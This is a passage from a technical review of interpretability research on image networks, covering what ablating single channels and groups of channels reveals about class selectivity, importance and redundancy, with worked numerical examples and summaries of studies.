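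The losses of 28 and 40 points need more caution because they are likely to be too high. The search picks the channels that hurt the class most when removed, and Zhou and colleagues describe only one set of validation images, so they seem to have used the same images to choose the channels and to measure the damage. Random channels are not quite a fair comparison, since they weren't chosen for the size of their effect. The gap is very large, though, so some of it is probably real.

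The best way to avoid picking a class after the fact is to predict it in advance, as one of their experiments did. They trained a simple classifier on the channels of three AlexNets to predict, from a channel's selectivity for each class, which class would lose most when that channel was removed. They then tested it on two other AlexNets, trained from different random starting values. It predicted the right class for 38% of the channels. A random guess would be right 0.3% of the time, although the fair baseline is probably higher, since some classes may be easier to damage than others. Selectivity clearly helps predict which class a channel's removal will hurt most, but the prediction was wrong for most channels.

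### Comparing channels from different layers

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, found another reason selective channels can look less important than they are. Early layers tend to compute general features that all later layers depend on, so removing an early neuron does a lot of damage even though it isn't selective. Later neurons are more selective, but other neurons in the same layer can often do the same job.

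Combining channels from different layers can reverse the relationship between selectivity and importance. In a made-up example, two early channels have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points respectively. Two late channels have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, the more selective channel matters more, but the rank correlation over all four channels is −0.6. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox.

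Amjad and colleagues trained 35 or 50 copies of several fully connected networks on small images and removed neurons in order of selectivity, which they measured by how much knowing the class changes the odds that a neuron is active. When they ranked the neurons of all layers together, removing the least selective ones first was no better than removing neurons at random. Within a single layer, the order mattered. In the first layer of networks trained on pictures of clothing, removing the 80 least selective of the 100 neurons left accuracy 15 points higher than removing 80 at random, while removing the 80 most selective left it 31 points lower.

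This explains only part of the result from Morcos and colleagues. Their networks met both conditions for the paradox: selectivity increased with depth, and removals in early layers did more damage. But they also calculated the correlation for each layer separately, and they didn't find the positive relation that the paradox would have hidden. The correlation was negative in the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network and absent in later ones. One possible reason is batch normalisation, which their convolutional networks used. Amjad and colleagues got inconclusive results whenever they combined it with dropout, a training method that randomly switches neurons off. They didn't test convolutional networks, and the relation reversed in one small network trained with dropout.

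Another possible reason that removing one selective channel from an early layer does so little is that other channels in the layer can fill in for it. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, took each channel of a small CIFAR-10 network and generated an image that activated it strongly while keeping the rest of its layer quiet. They then measured what share of the other channels in the layer responded to this image more strongly than the channel itself. For selective channels in the early layers, this share was high, so other channels could presumably replace them. The pattern weakened with depth, and a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet didn't show it. The measure is also crude, because two channels can respond strongly to the same image without carrying the same information.

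### Training a network to be less selective

Removing single channels underrates any property that several channels share, and Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, give this as one reason not to rely on the method. Another is that a trained network has adapted to the channels it has, so removing one can't show whether the network had to learn selective channels in the first place. They therefore controlled selectivity during training, by adding a term to the loss that the network minimises:

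loss = classification loss − α · (average selectivity)

Training penalises selective channels when α is negative and rewards them when α is positive. The average runs over the channels of each layer and then over the layers, so wide layers don't dominate it.

In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, average selectivity without the extra term was 0.35 and accuracy was 51.6%. A moderate penalty lowered selectivity to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. Accuracy returned to about its original level when selectivity fell to 0.12, and declined as selectivity fell further. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 could lose more than half of its selectivity without losing accuracy, and losing nearly all of it reduced accuracy by about 2 points. Rewarding selectivity hurt accuracy even at the smallest value of α tested, and a strong reward reduced the Tiny ImageNet network's accuracy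 to about 25%.

The penalty might only move selectivity from single channels to combinations of channels. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations. The highest selectivity they could find also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had not simply moved it there. But in the last two convolutional layers, the highest selectivity hardly changed. This exception matters because late layers are where people usually look for channels that detect objects. In those layers, the networks may have kept combinations that respond to single classes while the individual channels became less selective.

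The experiment shows that a network can work without much class selectivity in its channels, and sometimes work better, but an ordinary network may still use the selective channels it has. Fine-tuning after ablation has a similar problem, because it also tests what another network could do. An AlexNet trained with a selectivity penalty might recognise bedrooms well without a bed channel, but the AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues studied still lost 15 points on bedrooms when they removed its bed channel.

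A second paper by Leavitt and Morcos, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), argues that focusing on class selectivity in single neurons may mislead researchers, but it also describes an experiment that could show selective neurons are important. Suppose that some neurons respond to curves. If the network relies on them individually, removing one should reduce accuracy on round objects, and removing a more selective neuron should reduce it more. If the network relies on patterns across neurons instead, removing a direction that responds to curves should do more damage than removing any single neuron. This is a much better test than comparing selectivity with overall accuracy, because it predicts which images will be affected. It also concerns a feature, which need not be a class. The bed channel shows why this matters, since several classes in that network depend on beds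 even though beds are not a class themselves.

### How strongly a channel responds

The selectivity index ignores how strongly a channel responds, and later work suggests that this strength matters a good deal. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) sorted the units of each layer by selectivity and by average activation on all images. They defined selectivity as the plain difference between a unit's average activation on one class and on other classes. They divided each layer into 16 groups of equal size, from least to most selective and, within those, from least to most active. Then they set one group at a time to zero and recorded how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

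In all four convolutional networks tested, removing the group of channels that was both most selective and most active did the most damage. Few other groups had much effect in AlexNet and VGG-16, but the result was less clear-cut in ResNet-101 and MobileNetV2, where other groups mattered too. The size of the effect varied a lot between classes. Removing the most selective and active group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer pushed the correct answer down by almost 300 places for bookcases, while no removal had an effect larger than 60 places for juncos, a kind of bird.

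Hayne and colleagues also trained a new classifier on each group to see how much information it held about the class. Units that respond to most other classes but not to the class in question did very well, since a lack of response from them is evidence of that class. But removing them had no effect on the network's ability to recognise the class, so the network apparently doesn't need the information from those units.

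Strong activity might also predict damage simply because setting a very active unit to zero is a large change. Some of the damage could therefore be what Li and Janson call spoofing. Spoofing can't fully explain the results for AlexNet and VGG-16, where zeroing active but unselective groups did little harm, but it is a serious possibility for MobileNetV2, where very active groups consistently mattered. Repeating the experiment with a better replacement value than zero would help to settle this. The evidence is also thin outside AlexNet, since the other three networks were tested on only eight classes.

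People usually work out what a channel responds to by looking at the few images that activate it most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a channel's effect those images account for. They removed each channel of ResNet-50 in turn and measured the change in accuracy and loss on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. For each channel, they ranked the images by how strongly each one activated it and added up the sizes of the changes, whether good or bad. The table gives the average share of a channel's total effect that comes from its most activating images.

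| Most activating images | Share of effect, all channels | Share of effect, last stage of the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

Each ImageNet class has only 50 validation images. If a channel affected only one class, and that class activated it most, the 100 images that activate the channel most strongly would account for its entire effect. On average, they account for 1.5%. These images have nearly eight times the effect of an average image, but there are too few of them to make up much of the total. One channel in the last stage responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Someone who looked only at its top images would conclude that it detects snow and miss its response to dogs.

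The numbers may overstate how widely a channel's useful effects are spread, because they add up changes regardless of sign. Thousands of tiny, random changes therefore count towards the total, although they would mostly cancel out in the network's accuracy. But even with a generous allowance for this, the images that activate a channel most strongly seem to be a poor summary of what it does.

### Evidence from 2026

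The dispute has moved from single channels to groups and patterns, and to networks other than convolutional ones. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reviews the two studies from 2018 and treats neither as refuted. It presents them as using different proxies for importance, then examines a third, the size of individual weights. In the AlexNet experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the total size of a channel's weights was the only property associated with more damage both overall and to the worst-hit class.

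*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) repeats the class-by-class test in a general-purpose audio model. One experiment zeroed out 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz. Removing class-specific neurons affected genre recognition more than removing random ones did, and a second dataset gave a similar result. This agrees with the finding that selective units matter to particular classes and extends it to sound.

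*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) tests a possible improvement on selectivity. It breaks down an image network's hidden units into patterns, based either on how active the units are or on how much they contribute to the output. For each of ten classes, it gradually removes the pattern most closely correlated with the class and compares the damage to that class with the damage to another class chosen at random. Removing contribution-based patterns damaged the intended class significantly more than the other one. In the later layers of one of the two layer types tested, it also targeted the intended class significantly better than removing activity-based patterns did. This evidence is preliminary because the test used only ten images per class and a vision transformer, which has a different design from a convolutional network.

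A channel's selectivity, meaning what it responds to, is a useful but unreliable clue to which classes the network will classify less accurately if the channel is removed. It reveals little about how much overall accuracy will drop, because that also depends on how active the channel is, how much weight later layers give it, and whether other channels can compensate for its loss. Selectivity is therefore a sensible way to choose candidate channels for an explanation, as long as someone then removes them and measures the drop in accuracy for each class on new images.

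## Can a few channels carry the recognition of one class?

Removing channels one at a time shows which classes each channel affects, but recognising a class may take several channels together. Researchers have also removed sets of channels, or kept one set and switched off the rest of its layer, and measured the effect on a single class. In a layer of 512 channels, about 20 often seem to be enough to recognise one class. The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers measured accuracy.

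### How a channel gets its label

Bau and colleagues wanted to know what their channels detect as well as which ones matter. For each channel, they marked the image positions where its activation was in the top 1% over all images. A second network, trained to outline things in photographs, marked where each of 1,825 concepts appeared, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. They then measured the overlap as "intersection over union", or IoU:

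IoU = (share of positions that are active and show the concept) / (share of positions that are active or show the concept)

Each channel gets the label of the concept with the highest IoU. In the last convolutional layer of the VGG-16, the channels matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, and several concepts matched more than one channel. Earlier layers matched fewer kinds of object.

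The IoU scores are low even for good detectors. Channel 150 detects airplanes fairly well in new photographs but scores only 9.0%. This is partly because a channel's active region is defined to cover about 1% of all positions. If a concept covers 10% of all positions, a channel that is active only within those positions still can't score above 10%. The limit is also 10% for a concept that covers 0.1% of all positions.

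But a low score can also mean a poor match. Bau and colleagues list only matches that score at least 4%, a lenient cut-off. If a concept covers 1% of all positions, a channel reaches 4% when only about 8% of its active region lies on the concept. The outlining network also makes many mistakes, with an average IoU of 23.4% on objects. The label "snow" therefore means only that snow was the best match among the 1,825 concepts, and the channel may respond to other things too.

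### Twenty channels out of 512

The four most important channels for recognizing ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the top 20 channels brought accuracy on ski resorts close to chance but hardly changed overall accuracy. Keeping only those 20 left ski-resort accuracy at 77.7%.

Bau and colleagues repeated the ski resort experiment for every class, with a new set of 20 channels each time, and found a similar pattern. Removing a class's set lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while keeping only that set lowered it by 3.6 points on average.

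The 365 sets must overlap a great deal, because they have 7,300 slots in total and only 512 channels to fill them. The average channel therefore belongs to the sets of about 14 classes. Bau and colleagues also found that channels with a clear label tend to be important to many classes, while channels important to one class or none are harder to interpret. This makes sense if the channels detect things like snow and trees, which many kinds of place have in common. The ski-resort set would then combine channels that other classes also use, and none of them would have to detect ski resorts specifically.

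Further evidence comes from adversarial attacks, which make a network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Bau and colleagues attacked a photograph of a ski resort until the network classified it as a bedroom. The attack weakened the channels for snow, mountains, houses and trees and strengthened those for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked images, the channels that changed most were those that ablation had ranked as important to the original class or the false one. The attack sets no channel to zero, so the choice of replacement value can't explain this agreement. The agreement is still a correlation, since an attack changes many channels at once.

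### What the two-way test leaves out

The figures for ski resorts and for all classes come from different tests. Overall accuracy measures how often the network picks the right class out of 365. For a single class, Bau and colleagues used a balanced two-way test, here of whether a photograph shows a ski resort. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of ski-resort photographs that the network identifies as ski resorts and the share of other photographs that it identifies as something else. If the network classifies a bedroom as a car wash, the two-way test counts that as correct because neither is a ski resort.

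Three imaginary networks show how much the choice of test matters.

| Imaginary network | Accuracy on ski-resort photographs | Balanced two-way test | Accuracy over 365 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "ski resort" | 100% | 50% | 0.3% |
| Never answers "ski resort", otherwise perfect | 0% | 50% | 99.7% |
| Identifies every ski resort, guesses among the other classes elsewhere | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |

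With only the 20 ski-resort channels left, accuracy over all 365 classes was 2.1%. A perfect ski-resort detector that guessed on all other images would reach only 0.5%, so the low overall accuracy isn't evidence that these channels fail to recognize ski resorts.

The balanced accuracy of 77.7% is a bigger problem, because very different networks could produce it. One might identify 56% of the ski resorts and raise a false alarm on 0.6% of the other photographs, while another might identify 90% and raise a false alarm on 34.6%. On the 36,500 validation photographs, 100 per class, the first would produce about 220 false alarms and the second about 12,600, so only the first would be usable as a ski-resort detector.

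The two-way test is also easy because most of the other photographs look nothing like a ski resort. The 365 classes include ski slopes, snowfields and snowy mountains, but these make up less than 1% of the alternatives. A network that mistook every photograph from these three classes for a ski resort would lose only 0.4 points. The 20 channels may therefore be enough to tell ski resorts from kitchens and beaches, but the full network has to do much more. A harder test would compare ski resorts only with the classes that people might confuse with them.

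The drop in accuracy after removing the 20 channels shows that the network needs them to answer correctly, but it doesn't by itself show that the rest of the layer lacks the information to recognize ski resorts. Suppose the network answers with the highest-scoring class. Removing channels that raise the ski-resort score lowers that score on every photograph. If it always ends up below another class's score, the network never answers "ski resort" and is right 50% of the time. The remaining channels could still give ski resorts a higher ski-resort score than other photographs. Ranking all the photographs by this score after the removal would show whether the ski resorts still come first.

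### When accuracy on a class goes up

Some researchers measure accuracy only on photographs of the class itself, which ignores false alarms. Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *Quantitative Effectiveness Assessment and Role Categorization of Individual Units*, did this for hognose snakes, using a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. They ranked the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer by how consistent the spatial pattern of each channel's strongest activations was across 100 photographs of the class. This ranking doesn't use the network's output.

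Removing the 17 highest-ranked channels left accuracy at 9%. When Zhao and Zhang instead removed the lowest-ranked 96%, accuracy on the snakes rose from 58% to 92%. The network seemed to recognize the snakes much better with about 20 channels than with all 512. Other randomly chosen classes showed the same pattern.

This is probably because the network chooses the class with the highest score, so removing channels can help one class by lowering the scores of other classes more. Suppose the network wrongly classifies a photograph of a hognose snake because it scores 10 for the right class and 11 for another kind of snake. Removing some channels lowers the first score by 0.5 and the second by 3, so the right class now wins by 9.5 to 8. But if a photograph of the other snake originally scores 9 for hognose snake and 11 for the right class, the same removal changes these scores to 8.5 and 8,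 and the network now wrongly answers "hognose snake". A test on hognose snakes alone would not reveal this new error. Zhao and Zhang suggest that the channels they removed may be important to other classes.

Their experiment also shows that removing some of a layer's channels can do more damage than removing all of them, even though it removes less information. As they removed channels from the top of the ranking, the network's loss peaked at 8.53, compared with 7.26 when the whole layer was off. The remaining lower-ranked channels increased the loss for this class, presumably because they raised the scores of other classes.

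Accuracy on one class can improve even when overall accuracy falls sharply. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small fully connected network to recognise handwritten digits and removed the 20 units of its first hidden layer one at a time. Removing one of them lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 percentage points but raised accuracy on fives by 5.7 points. Meyes and colleagues think training sacrifices accuracy on a few digits to get many others right. Competition between classes could also explain the gain. The removal caused about 2,500 more errors on the 10,000 test digits, and if the damaged network answered "five" more often, it would get more real fives right too.

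They found the same thing in VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16. They removed groups of channels with similar weights, up to a quarter of a layer at a time. The network got worse at recognizing most classes but better at recognizing some, especially when the channels came from layers where removal did little harm overall.

Bau and colleagues also report that removing unimportant channels can improve accuracy on a single class. This gain is harder to dismiss because false alarms lower the score on the two-way test. Some channels may interfere with recognising one class, although the network may need them for others.

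Meyes and colleagues' small network also contains two units that can substitute for each other, so ranking units by the effect of removing each one alone underrates them. Removing both made the network misclassify more than half of the sixes that it still classified correctly after either one was removed alone. Other channels can't have substituted much for the 20 in the ski-resort set, since removing those 20 brought accuracy close to chance.

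Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the channels from either of VGG-19's two most important layers, then retrained the network with one pass through the training images. This restored most of the accuracy. The share of images for which the right class was among the network's five highest-scoring answers was less than 1 percentage point below its original value. Even with about 80% of a layer's channels removed, the difference stayed below 4 points. A network can therefore depend on a set of channels but need only a little training to work without them.

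### Groups of channels that push an answer together

The sets of channels described so far were chosen by scoring each channel separately. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* introduces CODEC, a method for finding groups of channels that affect the output together. The researchers applied it to the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

First, they use integrated gradients to calculate how much each channel contributes to the network's highest class score. They sum the contributions over all positions in the image to get one number per channel. Doing this for 50,000 images gives a table of channels by images. Unlike activations after a ReLU, contributions can be negative, because an active channel may lower the score. Contributions are also concentrated in fewer channels than activations are, and more so in later layers.

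The second step compresses this table. For each image, an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input from a simpler description, approximates the list of contributions c as

c ≈ D · z

Each column of D is a mode, which assigns a weight of zero or more to every channel. The list z gives the strength of each mode in the image, with values below a threshold set to zero. Training minimizes the squared error ‖c − D · z‖². If three channels usually raise the top score on the same images, one mode with high weights on all three can represent them. The researchers allowed three times as many modes as channels and used only the positive contributions. On average, the modes explained 85% of the variance in the contributions.

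The modes matched ImageNet classes better than single channels did, although the autoencoder never received any class labels. They also matched classes better than modes made from activations, especially in the middle of the network. The comparison with activation modes is a little unfair, because a contribution depends on which class has the highest score and so already contains some information about the class. For example, a channel in the last layer with an activation of 2 contributes 1.0 if its weight for the highest-scoring class is 0.5, and −0.6 if that weight is −0.3. The advantage over single channels is more convincing, because it also holds when the single channels are measured by their contributions.

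To test the modes, the researchers found the one that best matched each of the 1,000 classes. They then removed the channels with the highest weights in that mode, or kept only those channels, and compared the effect on the class with the effect on another class chosen at random. Modes made from contributions identified necessary and sufficient channels more reliably than modes made from activations, and with them, fewer channels had to be removed before the network stopped recognizing a class.

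The black widow spider test used the two best-matching modes. Removing only 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only selected channels produced a network that could classify black widows and nothing else. For the broader category of dogs, removing channels from the combined dog modes in the last four blocks eliminated the network's ability to classify dogs, with little effect on other images.

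The removal results are good evidence of necessity and specificity because they include a direct comparison with other classes. The results from keeping channels are weaker evidence, because a network that labels every photograph "black widow" would also score 100% on black widows and zero on everything else. CODEC's researchers measure each class's accuracy relative to its original value, which doesn't count false alarms. Bau and colleagues' older two-way test is stricter in this respect, since that network would score only 50% on it. CODEC's researchers also tested on images from the same 50,000 they had used to find the modes and match them to classes, whereas Bau and colleagues used separate images for testing.

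Removing channels became much more effective between blocks 6 and 7. The researchers suggest that the network may begin to represent meaning differently at this depth. The architecture could also be responsible, because block 7 (the blocks are numbered 0 to 15) is where ResNet-50 doubles its channels from 512 to 1,024 and shrinks its grid from 28×28 to 14×14. From there on, removing 2% of the channels means removing twice as many. Repeating the test on a network that doesn't change size at this depth would help distinguish the two explanations.

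### Units for faces and scenes

Other experiments use categories studied in neuroscience. The human brain has regions that respond mainly to faces and others that respond mainly to scenes, and damage to such a region can impair recognition of one category and spare the rest. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, found that networks trained to recognise both faces and objects similarly developed separate systems for the two, without being built to do so. Other categories also separated, but to varying degrees, so faces may be an unusually favourable case.

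In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained an AlexNet without labels to give similar features to altered copies of the same photograph and different features to different photographs. They used a separate set of pictures to identify units that respond more to faces, bodies, scenes or written words than to the other categories. They then trained a simple classifier on the network's last features to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Finally, they set one group of units to zero throughout the network and measured the drop in accuracy for every class.

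ImageNet has no class for faces, but removing the face units lowered accuracy on other classes, most of all on several dog breeds and on classes whose photographs often contain people, such as seat belts and cradles. For the ten classes that suffered most, top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's top five guesses, fell by 53.2 points on average. Removing the scene units raised it by 2.4 points on the same ten classes. Prince and colleagues picked the ten classes with one set of images and measured the damage with another, which avoided the bias of choosing the worst-hit classes and measuring their losses on the same images.

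The damage was also predictable, since classes that had activated a group of units more strongly lost more accuracy when that group was removed, with an average correlation of −0.57. Removing random groups of the same size didn't produce this relation. These experiments are among the best evidence of specificity because the researchers chose the units using one set of pictures and found distinct, predictable damage on another.

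However, the groups aren't small. In the first fully connected layer of trained networks, 35.7% of the units were selective for one of the four categories. When Prince and colleagues removed only the 1% most face-selective units in each layer, the correlation between activation and damage was −0.54, not much weaker than the −0.61 for all face units, so the same classes tended to be damaged most. But a correlation doesn't measure the size of the damage, so this doesn't show that the top 1% carry most of the recognition.

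Janini (2025) studied a ResNet-50 trained in a similar way and also concluded that properties of the brain's face and scene regions can emerge without specialised training goals, though the tests revealed some specific shortcomings. This supports the claim about how such units arise, but only removing them can show whether the network needs them.

In a further experiment, Prince and colleagues switched off the face units in the first five layers and left the sixth alone. The sixth layer's response to faces then dropped sharply compared with its response to other pictures. Face units in successive layers therefore seem to depend on one another, which an experiment on a single layer can't show.

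When Bau and colleagues tested whether 20 channels in one layer could carry the recognition of a class, they left all the earlier layers intact. The 20 channels therefore carry the result of a computation that may involve most of the network. The experiment also tested only one set of 20 for each class, so a different set might have done as well.

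## How redundant are the channels of a convolutional network?

Whether a different set would have done as well depends on how much the channels of a layer overlap. Researchers have found a lot of overlap and usually call it redundancy, but they use that word for at least five different properties:

- Two channels are *correlated* if their activations rise and fall together.
- A channel is *linearly redundant* if its activation is a weighted sum of the activations of other channels in its layer.
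- A channel is *prunable* if removing it hardly changes the network's output.
- A channel is *locally replaceable* to the degree that other channels in its layer can supply what it supplied.
- A layer has *diffused redundancy* if almost any random subset of its channels, above a certain size, serves a newly trained classifier nearly as well as the whole layer.

A channel can be redundant in one of these senses and not in another. Suppose 100 channels vary independently and by equal amounts, and one more channel is always their sum. The sum's correlation with each of the 100 is only 0.1, so comparing channels two at a time would show almost no overlap. But the sum is linearly redundant, because the other channels determine it completely.

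### Opposite and rotated filters

The simplest case of redundancy is a filter that nearly copies another. Some filters also come in opposite pairs, where each weight in one is roughly the negative of the matching weight in the other. *Channel Redundancy and Overlap in Convolutional Neural Networks with Channel-wise NNK Graphs* (Bonet, Ortega and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 study by Shang and colleagues that detected such pairs.

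If one filter of a pair computes z at some position, the other computes −z (ignoring biases), so before the ReLU each is linearly redundant given the other. The ReLU changes these values to max(0, z) and max(0, −z). A z of 3 gives activations of 3 and 0, while a z of −3 gives 0 and 3. When the first channel is 0, the second could be 1 or 10, so its value can't be recovered from the first. If z is normally distributed around zero, the correlation between the two channels is −0.47, and a linear estimate of one from the other explains at most 22% of its variance. The network would therefore lose information if it lost either channel, even though the two filters have almost the same weights apart from their sign.

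*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reported that networks learn many transformed copies of the same feature, such as rotated copies. For example, a 2×2 filter with the weights 1, −1 in both rows responds to vertical edges that are bright on the left. Rotating it gives a filter with 1, 1 in the top row and −1, −1 in the bottom row, which responds to horizontal edges that are bright on top. On a patch whose left column is 1 and whose right column is 0, the first filter computes 2 and the second computes 0. A person who saw one filter could write down the other, but neither channel can replace the other because the two filters respond to different images.

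Adding the two filters gives a third, with the weights 2, 0 and 0, −2, which responds to diagonal edges. Its output always equals the sum of the other two outputs before the ReLU, but not always after it. If the bottom-left pixel is 1 and the others are 0, the three filters compute 1, −1 and 0, and the activations are 1, 0 and 0. The next layer receives only the activations, so measurements taken before the ReLU can show more redundancy than that layer could use.

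### Linearly redundant but not prunable

A network can depend on a channel even when it has an exact copy of that channel. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Frivolous Units* by constructing an example.

Suppose that the last layer before the output has two channels with activations 2 and 1, and that the output gives them weights of 3 and −1. The output is 3·2 − 1·1 = 5. Now copy both channels, so that the activations are 2, 1, 2, 1. To set the new weights, add a large number b to the old ones and halve the result for the first copies, then subtract b from the old ones and halve the result for the second copies. With b = 100, this gives

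- first copies: ½(3 + 100) = 51.5 and ½(−1 + 100) = 49.5
- second copies: ½(3 − 100) = −48.5 and ½(−1 − 100) = −50.5

The output is 51.5·2 + 49.5·1 − 48.5·2 − 50.5·1 = 103 + 49.5 − 97 − 50.5, which is still 5. This holds for any activations, because b cancels out. Every channel now has an exact duplicate, but removing one has a huge effect:

| Removed | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 |
| First copy of channel 1 | −98 |
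| Second copy of channel 1 | 102 |
| Both copies of channel 1 | −1 |

Removing the first copy shifts the output by 103, but removing both shifts it by only 6, the same as removing channel 1 from the original network. Removing one copy at a time therefore makes each look about 17 times as important as the feature they carry. In the earlier example, where either of two channels was enough, the same test made both look unimportant.

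Replacing the first copy with a better constant than zero doesn't solve the problem. If channel 1 varies between 1 and 3 from image to image, 2 is a reasonable constant, but the output is still off by up to 51.5. Replacing the first copy with the activation of the second leaves the output at exactly 5. Training usually penalises large weights, so a real network is unlikely to contain such an extreme case, but milder versions are quite possible. Any two channels that later layers subtract from each other behave a little like this.

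Conversely, a channel can be prunable without being linearly redundant. Suppose the original two channels are joined by a third that varies independently of them and has an output weight of 0. No combination of the other channels reproduces its activation, but the output is 5 with or without it. A channel that exactly copies another and has an output weight of 0 is redundant in both senses.

### What do wider networks do with the extra channels?

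Casper and colleagues call units "frivolous" if they are prunable or linearly redundant. They wanted to know why very wide networks do no worse than narrow ones on new images, even though they have much more room to memorise the training data. They trained the same networks at several widths, from a quarter to four times the normal number of channels per layer, and counted the prunable and linearly redundant units.

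They counted prunable units by switching off randomly chosen ones and estimating how many could be switched off before 20% of the network's answers changed. They counted linearly redundant units using principal components, the directions in which a layer's activations vary most, each at right angles to the earlier ones. If a layer has 512 channels and 200 components account for 95% of the variance, then 312 channels count as redundant.

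The paper shows with a short argument that doubling the width of an untrained network should double both counts. If the counts more than double in a trained network, a disproportionate share of the extra width is therefore going into frivolous units.

In ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet, the number of prunable units and the number of linearly redundant channels both more than doubled each time the width doubled. The first grew much faster than the network, and the second only slightly faster. In Inception-v3, the number of prunable units again grew faster than the network, but the number of linearly redundant channels did not always. The two widest versions of Inception-v3 were too large for the available hardware, so Casper and colleagues widened a single layer instead. Since the two counts grow at such different rates, they evidently measure different things in trained networks as well as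 in constructed ones.

A smaller experiment with AlexNets trained on CIFAR-10 supports the same conclusion. Depending only on the spread of the random starting weights, the extra width produced mostly prunable units in some networks and mostly linearly redundant units in others. Accuracy held up in both cases. Dropout and a penalty on large weights changed the trends only modestly.

The prunability test treats every position of a channel as a separate unit, so its counts are only indirectly about channels. It removes random positions from all the channels of a layer and rarely removes a whole channel. This is probably milder than removing whole channels, because neighbouring positions of a channel tend to have similar values. The linear test treats each channel as one unit.

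Only some of the channels that a wider network gains are useless. When the width doubled, the number of units that were not frivolous also grew, although it less than doubled, so a wider network still has more distinct channels to choose from. Frivolous units are not a sign that a network has learned something general, since Casper and colleagues found that the number of linearly redundant units grew faster than the network even when the training labels were random.

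### Almost any half of the features

Prunability and linear redundancy are properties of particular channels. One can instead pick channels at random and measure how much of the layer's information they hold. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) does this with the features that a network passes to its output layer. In ResNet-50, each of these features is the average of one of the last 2,048 channels.

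They froze a network trained on ImageNet, kept a random subset of the features, and trained a new linear classifier on that subset for a different task. Then they compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on all the features. Their measure is

diffused redundancy = 1 − k/n

where n is the number of features and k is the smallest number that reaches a chosen share of the full accuracy, on average over random subsets of that size. The table shows what share of the features they could discard at random and keep 90% of the full accuracy. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, Flowers has 102 classes and Pets has 37.

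| Network | Features | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 2,048 | 95% | 80% | 50% | 95% |

About 205 random features of ResNet-50 are therefore enough for CIFAR-10 or Pets, but Flowers takes about 1,640. These figures are coarse, because Nanda and colleagues tried only a few subset sizes and drew five subsets of each. They are also relative to each network's full accuracy, so we can't use them to tell which network has better features. On Flowers, ResNet-50 needs more than three times as many features as ResNet-18 has in total, but the accuracy it has to match may be higher.

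The five random subsets gave very similar accuracies. If a few features had carried most of the information, accuracy would have depended on whether a subset included them. So the information these tasks need must be spread over the layer, which is what "diffused" means.

Random subsets seem to work well because, once they include more than about 20% of the features, they capture most of what any subset of directions of the same size could. Nanda and colleagues compared k random features with the first k principal components, which capture as much of the layer's variance as any k directions can. The principal components did better below about 20% of the features, but above that the two were nearly equal.

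They also tried k random mixtures of all the features, and these did significantly worse than k single features. This is a bit surprising, since a mixture draws on the whole layer. The result suggests that single channels are better units than arbitrary directions, at least for this purpose. However, all the classifiers had the same training recipe, which may have suited the mixtures less well.

Diffused redundancy depends on having a wide layer. When the final layer of a ResNet-50 had only 8 features, the new classifiers needed almost all of them. But dropout and a penalty on correlation between features had almost no effect on how many features Nanda and colleagues could discard, so a layer with less correlated features can evidently be just as redundant in this sense.

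As Nanda and colleagues discarded more features, a few classes accounted for most of the lost accuracy, and the differences in accuracy between classes grew. A subset of features that keeps 90% of the full accuracy may therefore still fail badly on some classes.

Each subset gets a new classifier, so these results don't show that the original network can do without half of its channels. In the example with b = 100, removing both first copies leaves activations of 2 and 1, and the original weights give −48.5·2 − 50.5·1 = −147.5. A new classifier on the same two channels could learn the weights 3 and −1 and get 5 again. The two channels still contain all the information, but the original network can't use it. Nanda and colleagues' experiment measures what information is available in a set of channels, but an explanation of a network's behaviour has to be about what that network uses.

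For the same reason, diffused redundancy doesn't refute the ski-resort result. A new classifier might be able to recognise ski resorts from many random halves of the last layer of Bau and colleagues' network, but the network itself still needed the 20 channels to recognise them.

### How well can the rest of the layer fill in?

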